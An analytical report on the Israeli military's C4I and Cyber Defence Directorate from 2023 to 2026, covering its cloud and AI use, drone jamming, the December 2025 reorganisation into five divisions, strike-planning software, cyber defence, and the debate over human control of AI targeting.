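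An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found, using internal company information, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been in the week before the October 2023 attack. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. The first figure depends heavily on how little the military used these services before the war. Both figures cover the whole military, so they don't measure the directorate's own use.

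Much of the criticism concerned the companies' responsibility for what the army did with their products. Truthout's *US Tech Giants Are Storing Data for Israeli Military* relayed the charge of "direct participation and collaboration" in genocide. Gabriel Schubiner, a former Google employee who campaigns against the contracts, argued that the companies' ethical principles have no real effect because the companies cannot know in real time how a customer uses their services. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said neither Google nor Amazon had disclosed what human rights checks it made before signing Project Nimbus, their $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. Google had said publicly that it worked only with civilian agencies, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a *Washington Post* report that Google's cloud employees had worked directly with the IDF to provide AI tools.

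Anatoly Kushnir, whose company Comm-IT helped military units move to the cloud, replied that the same firms run similar systems for the American and British governments and for NATO. He also said that the army's most secret information and its operational systems were not on the civilian cloud, although some intelligence material was. That precedent is a good reason to expect the business to continue, but it does not answer Schubiner's objection, which would apply to those governments too.

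Some people in the army worried about the security of sending information to an outside company. An intelligence source who asked about this was told that the value of the cloud was far greater than the risk. One solution is to install the companies' AI software on military servers with no internet connection. Colonel Assaf Navot, a former army technology officer who had moved to Comm-IT, said this gives the army less than the full commercial service but still allows very fast progress.

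Dembinsky also claimed that attackers had made more than three billion attempts against the military's cloud since the war began, The Record reported. Urgent Communications' *IDF has rebuffed 3 billion cyberattacks since Oct. 7, colonel claims* adds that the targets included systems ground forces use to share information during combat, and that Dembinsky said the army had blocked the attacks. She gave no details of the attacks. A total that large almost certainly includes automated probes, so it gives little idea of how many attempts were serious.

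### Eran Niv's term

Eran Niv had led the directorate for almost 21 months when the war began, and he stayed for another year. The main programme of his term was "To the Edge of the Dimension", the reform of the corps, which was unfinished by October 2023. Karadi, who served under Niv, told the corps in October 2022 that it had to combine communications, networked warfare, information, control of the spectrum and cyber defence into a single effort. Niv spent much of his last year expanding systems that suddenly had far more users.

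Niv handed over to Aviad Dagan on October 28, 2024. Fabian reported that Niv was retiring after a 35-year career. The heads of Military Intelligence and Unit 8200, by contrast, had resigned that summer and autumn and publicly accepted responsibility for October 7.

### The 5114th Battalion and a quarter of the drones

The directorate took part in the fighting most directly through electronic warfare. Many drones need radio signals to navigate or receive commands. A jammer can drown out those signals, and other equipment can replace them with false ones, so that the drone loses its way or crashes. The 5114th Spectrum Battalion, part of the directorate's Spectrum Warfare Center, does this work. The directorate had developed the capability for defence, but Fabian reports that during the war the IDF also learned to use it offensively, for example to disrupt enemy communications.

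Some of the battalion's soldiers entered Gaza with the ground brigades to bring down drones. When Iran launched missiles and drones at Israel on the night of April 13, 2024, the IDF pulled the battalion out of Gaza and spread it around the country. It faced Iranian drones again in June 2025. The Jerusalem Post (2025) explained that jamming drones, even those that air defences could have shot down, saved some of Israel's limited supply of interceptors.

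The battalion's best-known statistic has two versions. Fabian reports in *The Times of Israel* that, according to military officials, the battalion took out some 25 percent of the 1,100 drones that Iran launched in the twelve-day war of June 2025. Rosenne credits the Spectrum Warfare Center with taking out 25 percent of all drones sent towards Israel since October 7, 2023, which would also include drones from Lebanon, Yemen and Iraq over more than two years.

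Rosenne's footnote cites a report by Israel Wullman on the Israeli news site Ynet, dated December 2, 2025. CTech's *IDF unveils new AI command as Israel prepares for the next decade*, which acknowledges a contribution from Ynet, also says roughly a quarter over two years. Fabian's article covers the same reorganisation announcement, so both versions probably come from the military's briefing that day, and one reporter may have attached the percentage to the wrong period. Fabian's version is safer to use because it names a campaign and a total. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF races to space in preparation for future wars, tech chief says* repeated it in June 2026 without new evidence.

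A quarter of 1,100 is about 275 drones, but near the end of the June war the IDF's *Dozens of Iranian UAVs Intercepted With Electronic Warfare During Operation “Rising Lion”* (2025) credited the battalion with stopping only "dozens" in recent days. Ynet's *IDF used electronic warfare to bring down dozens of Iranian drones* gave the same figure and put the number launched at over 1,000. Later analysis may have raised the count, or the December figure may include drones that jamming only helped to stop. It is often hard to tell whether jamming or a malfunction caused a drone to crash, and the military has not explained how it assigned credit.

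## The AI division and the new structure, December 2025 to December 2026

Aviad Dagan, who had run the directorate's data programme before the war, became its head on October 28, 2024. He had earlier commanded the Hatzerim airbase. Ynetnews' *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'* reports that he co-founded several civilian start-ups, including the parking-payment company Pango, and re-enlisted in 2005. Fabian describes him as a wartime navigator in the air force's 201st Squadron who reportedly took part in strikes on Iran two days before his appointment. The Jerusalem Post, which calls him a pilot, reported that he flew over Iran again in June 2025, while heading the directorate. The directorate's software planned most of those strikes.

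Dagan still held the post on October 13, 2026, when Hatoni reported in People and Computers that Dagan had attended a change of command at Shahar, one of the directorate's software units.

Dagan said he wanted to build an efficient "machine" for the coming decade, "to turn one tank into a hundred tanks, one soldier into a hundred fighters". This could mean giving a tank crew the help of other forces. If a drone marks a missile team that the crew cannot see from a narrow street, the crew can avoid it or pass the target to a helicopter with a clear shot. It could also mean having one crew direct several unmanned vehicles, which would come closer to multiplying the tank itself. Either way, the tank carries no more shells than before, one missile can still destroy it, and a helicopter helping one crew cannot help another at the same time. Dagan gave no measure for the hundredfold gain, and it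 is best read as a slogan.

### Five divisions

The IDF completed the reorganisation of the directorate on December 2, 2025. The table combines the accounts of Fabian and Ynetnews.

| Division | Function | Head | Main units named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and C4I Corps | Operations and the signals profession | Brig. Gen. Omer Cohen, chief signals officer | C4I Corps |
| Force build-up | Strategy, policy, long-term planning and partnerships | Brig. Gen. Yael Grossman, the directorate's chief of staff | None |
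| Spectrum and communications (Sphera) | Radio spectrum, electronic warfare, long-distance and satellite communications | Brig. Gen. Racheli Dembinsky | Spectrum Warfare Center, Maof, Hosen, Prisma |
| Information and AI (Bina) | Software, data, cloud computing and AI for the whole military | Brig. Gen. B. | Matzpen, Mamram, Shahar, AI Center of Excellence, Basmach |
| Cyber defence | Protection of the IDF's networks and systems | Brig. Gen. L. | None |

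Fabian counts two new divisions, Sphera and Bina. Ynetnews also includes the force build-up division, for a total of three, but calls it the "Manpower Building Division", almost certainly a mistranslation of the Hebrew term for building up forces. Grossman came to the force build-up division from Lotem, which closed in the reorganisation.

Lotem had built systems for everyone, but under what the directorate calls a "capsule" model, each division now manages its own field. According to CTech, this should free the divisions from slow, centralised processes. Sphera, for example, has its own development centres and engineers, so it need not wait for a software unit that also serves the manpower directorate. But the directorate has spent two decades trying to stop the air force, navy and ground forces from building systems that cannot work together, and five self-sufficient divisions could repeat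 the problem on a smaller scale. Grossman's division, which sets policy across all of them, is presumably responsible for preventing that.

Bina includes Mamram, Matzpen and the military's programming school, Basmach, as well as AI specialists. One brigadier general therefore controls the central computers, many of the programmers who write software for them and the school that trains new ones. Unit 8200 remains in Military Intelligence, so CTech's statement that Bina would consolidate nearly all of the military's AI units is too broad.

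About half of the directorate's personnel serve in the directorate, and the other half serve in units across the army, navy and air force. They work in 33 technological professions. Women make up nearly half of the personnel and 40 percent of the senior command, and two of them, Grossman and Dembinsky, head two of the five divisions. In December 2025, thousands of personnel were moving to a new campus in Beersheba, in the south, which will house the directorate's headquarters. The General Staff and the brigade commanders met at the campus on November 2, 2026 for a forum on AI.

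### Bina's projects

The best-known project is software that transcribes radio traffic from tanks, aircraft and ships within seconds and stores it in a database. A brigade commander can then check, for instance, which companies have reported wounded without calling each one. On October 7, 2023, Southern Command found Colonel Uri Levin a drone because an officer happened to recognise his voice. With a searchable transcript, someone who did not know him might have noticed his call. A transcript would not have helped units whose radios were out of range, and the software can get a grid reference wrong when it is shouted over gunfire.

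Reports of the December 2025 announcement disagree on whether the tool was ready. Fabian listed it among capabilities in development, Ynetnews wrote that the directorate had recently developed it, and CTech wrote that the directorate had "rolled out" the system. The tool may have been in use on some networks but not yet on others.

Genie, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT that runs inside the military's classified systems, was in use by the 2026 war with Iran, which Israel calls Operation Roaring Lion. According to Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, Bina developed it and connected it to operational databases. It answers questions about orders, summarises secret documents and describes what happens in a video. Officers first regarded it as an office aid, but during the war the IDF built it into its main command systems, where it also advises commanders on how to manage combat.

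Lieutenant Colonel N., who heads a staff branch in the division, described two more projects in an interview with the Israeli outlet Walla that The Jerusalem Post carried. The first, Osnat, helps write military exercises by constructing scenarios, including ones in which the army works with the police, ambulance and fire services. Normally, several people have to work out how an enemy might behave, invent a scenario and plan alternative ways it could unfold. N. said that Osnat was already in use but had room to grow. The second project, for procurement, was in its early stages. It is meant to find suppliers, check requirements and test price estimates before the army asks for bids, and N. expected it to save many millions of shekels.

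Most of the remaining work was still research or a plan:

- A system for identifying casualties faster was in development in December 2025. The military did not explain how it would work.
- During the 2026 war, Bina led research with the Home Front Command, which is responsible for civil defence, into better public warnings and predictions of where missiles would land. Ynetnews' *Shaping the new battlefield* reports that the Home Front Command was already using AI at impact sites to estimate who might be hurt. That is a separate tool from the casualty system.
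- N. wanted software to turn large numbers of videos into text and look for patterns, such as many people broadcasting in distress. He had in mind the films that flooded social networks on October 7 while the army did not know where the main attacks were.
- Ynetnews gives Bina the task of building up combat robotics, but names no robot or programme that it has produced.

Reservists are supposed to speed up this work. During the war, senior officers noticed that reservists from technology companies could solve problems that soldiers had been working on for months. The division therefore set up AIDF, an all-reservist unit, to work with different branches, particularly those without their own software houses. N. said that the unit was still recruiting, would have about 100 posts in its first phase and was showing "initial, modest sparks". In May 2026 the directorate added Alumot, a unit of combat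 soldiers, researchers and AI experts. Dagan said it would make the directorate's information and AI capabilities available to soldiers at the front.

### Matzpen in the 2026 war

Colonel Rotem Bashi, Matzpen's commander, calls the unit "the operational digital body". It is the IDF's largest software development unit and, according to Ynetnews, the only one that develops command systems for the General Staff. Bashi described two missions: giving every branch the same operational picture, and building data stores with AI tools that answer commanders' questions.

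The IDF plans strikes mainly with three programs. Lohem, which came into use in June 2025 after years of development, takes account of available forces, munitions and fuel. Gantt-IT manages the timetable to prevent bombs from falling while Israeli troops are at the target and to keep two units from attacking the same place. Maestro shows the plan and its progress to everyone involved, from the air force to a division commander in the north. Officers used to settle much of this by telephone. Bashi said AI also helps build attack plans and assess the damage afterwards.

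Matzpen also wrote "translators" that let Israeli and American systems exchange locations. If an American drone finds a group of fighters in Iran, the position can go straight to an Israeli pilot's system. The directorate faced the same problem of incompatible formats inside the IDF in 2003, but Israel cannot tell the American military which format to use. Translation is therefore the practical solution, though programmers have to revise the translators whenever either side changes its software.

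Bashi said that an anti-tank alert had reached a soldier at the front within two seconds and saved several troops. The IDF says that recent upgrades saved lives in at least two incidents in Lebanon. But Bashi was describing the unit's own product, and successful examples do not show how often alerts are late or false. Bashi acknowledged the danger of overwhelming users, and said that the directorate had a programme to stop them receiving duplicate platforms.

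### Cyber defence

Dagan warned in December 2025 that Israel and the United States faced unprecedented cyber threats that the public was largely unaware of. All Israel News' *Israeli military cyber chief warns of unprecedented cyber threats against Israel* quotes him as saying that Israel could not "sit on its laurels". In September 2026, Brigadier General L. told the cyber defence division's anniversary conference that AI had begun to change the rules in cyberspace and that the division had blocked wartime attempts to harm Israel from near and far. His remarks, as published by the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, included no example of an AI-assisted attack. The site added its own examples, including Iranian attempts to get into journalists' phones with messages written to suit each target.

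CyberDome was the directorate's eleventh joint exercise with US Cyber Command. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF cmndr says Israel, US joint cyber drill focused on new Iranian AI hacks*, published on December 3, 2026, reports that about 50 specialists from each country spent a week preparing at a classified American facility and then a week there on the exercise itself. A team playing the enemy attacked with the latest AI tools, and the defenders had an AI tool that the two militaries had developed together for the drill. This was the first CyberDome in which AI was a leading part of both attack and defence.

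An unnamed senior IDF commander told the newspaper that the military had faced more than 3,000 substantial and sophisticated cyberattacks. The article's subheading places them in the last year, while its text refers only to "the recent period". Dembinsky's wartime figure for attempts on the military's cloud was three billion, about a million times higher, so the commander was evidently counting much more selectively. Neither officer explained what counts as an attack.

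In separate civilian figures, the Israel National Cyber Directorate registered about 1,600 hostile incidents in June 2025 and some 4,800 in June 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by L'Orient Today, *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026). The directorate's head is Yossi Karadi, the former chief signals officer. The IDF told The Jerusalem Post that it had seen a similar rise.

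According to the newspaper, no attack on the IDF has succeeded to the extent that some hacks of top American agencies have. That does not rule out smaller breaches, such as Hamas's hack of the army's Olar phones. The commander worried about satellites, vehicle networks, radios, clouds and optical technology, most of which the directorate runs or connects. Walla's *לקחי ה-7 באוקטובר* reported that in November 2026 the directorate also practised restoring command in the north and south at the same time after physical damage to communications.

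### Other claims to AI, robots and space

The Defense Ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration, like Bina, also has a mandate for military AI. The ministry inaugurated it on December 31, 2024, as its first new administration in more than two decades. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025), the administration's task is to lead research, development and force build-up in AI and autonomous systems for every military branch. Eyal Zamir initiated it as the ministry's director general and later, as Chief of Staff, planned a similar body inside the IDF.

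Zamir announced in July 2026 that the IDF would soon finalise a General Staff structure for robotics, drones and AI, according to JNS's *Zamir* (2026). By September he had settled plans for an unmanned systems and AI branch. CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* reports that it will oversee robots on land, at sea and in the air. JNS's *IDF to launch new branch dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* (2026) adds that Zamir ordered the branch to be inaugurated at Hanukkah, which began on the evening of December 4. In early November, The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* had described the branch as already set up, alongside Bina and Sphera. It may have had staff by then but not yet formally opened.

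Combat robotics seems to be moving away from Bina. On October 20, 2026, Elisha Ben Kimon reported for Ynet that the IDF was creating a robotics division in the Depth Command, the headquarters for operations deep in enemy territory. The Jerusalem Post also mentions a robotics unit in the Technology and Logistics Directorate, with instructions to buy more robots. It would be sensible for Bina to handle data and software, the new branch to write the doctrine for using unmanned forces, and the ministry to manage research and industrial contracts, but Zamir did not specify this division in his announcements. A ground robot that finds a target needs software, a radio link and somebody to direct it, and at least three organisations could claim part of that work.

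In June 2026 Grossman told The Jerusalem Post that the IDF needed a strong presence in space to get data to its forces wherever they needed it. She said new satellite communications had been a huge part of how the air force used large amounts of data so far from Israel. She wanted future satellites to carry several payloads and relay more data. Grossman preferred not to discuss a separate space command and called instead for a mechanism to coordinate everyone involved. Many groups already were, and the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Against the Backdrop of the Campaign in Iran* credits the ministry's engineers, industry, the directorate, the air force and Unit 9900, Military Intelligence's imagery unit.

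Zamir chose a more centralised solution. The October appointments included the head of a new space division in the Planning Directorate, which will build and operate space capabilities. On December 2, Zamir said that the space branch would eventually become an independent command with its own major general on the General Staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*. Sphera was to handle satellite communications under the 2025 structure. It may keep that role, but the C4I Directorate looks unlikely to lead the IDF in space.

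### AI targeting and the decision to fire

The best-known criticism of Israeli AI targeting concerns Military Intelligence. In 2023 and 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call described the Gospel, which recommended buildings to bomb in Gaza, and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. Their intelligence sources said that officers often approved Lavender's suggestions after only a cursory check. A 2024 *Washington Post* investigation focused on Unit 8200. According to Ynetnews' summary, it claimed that choosing targets with AI let the military strike faster but made it less focused and caused many more casualties. Microsoft's September 2025 decision to cut ties also concerned Unit 8200.

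None of these investigations holds the C4I directorate responsible for choosing targets. The closest criticism concerns Mamram's use of commercial cloud services and the AI in Hunter, the wartime application that detects patterns of behaviour. But the directorate's systems help act on a target once someone else has nominated it. Lohem assigns aircraft to it, and Matzpen recently connected Maestro to Panorama, which shows what Military Intelligence is collecting. These programs can get mistaken intelligence to a pilot faster, but they could also get a late warning about civilians there in time.

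The IDF responds to ethical concerns by saying that AI does not decide to open fire and that a human always makes the final decision. N. described the aim as a picture "that helps the person make a decision". Bashi was a little more guarded, saying that AI "does not replace people entirely". These assurances do not specify how much time the person has or what that person sees. Ynetnews put the pace in 2026 at more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, and planners had prepared some strikes long before, so the average does not measure how carefully anyone examined a particular target. Still, at that pace, a promise of human approval means little without knowing what the approval involves.

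Zamir had described a different future in December 2024, while still at the ministry. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *AI Isn't Just Another Innovation* (2024) quotes him predicting "fully autonomous units operating as one, capable of making their own decisions". He expected the new abilities to support human forces in the near future, and AI robots to dominate the battlefield within ten to fifteen years, perhaps sooner. In September 2026 he again spoke of unmanned systems carrying out "independent missions".

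These statements do not strictly contradict the officers' assurances, which describe current practice, and a vehicle can choose its own route without deciding whom to shoot. But Zamir did not exclude the decision to fire from those a machine could make, and enemy jamming will make that omission harder to ignore. An armed robot that loses its radio link cannot receive permission to fire, so it must either hold its fire or act on authority its commander gave it beforehand. Keeping a person in control therefore depends partly on the directorate's oldest job, maintaining communications.
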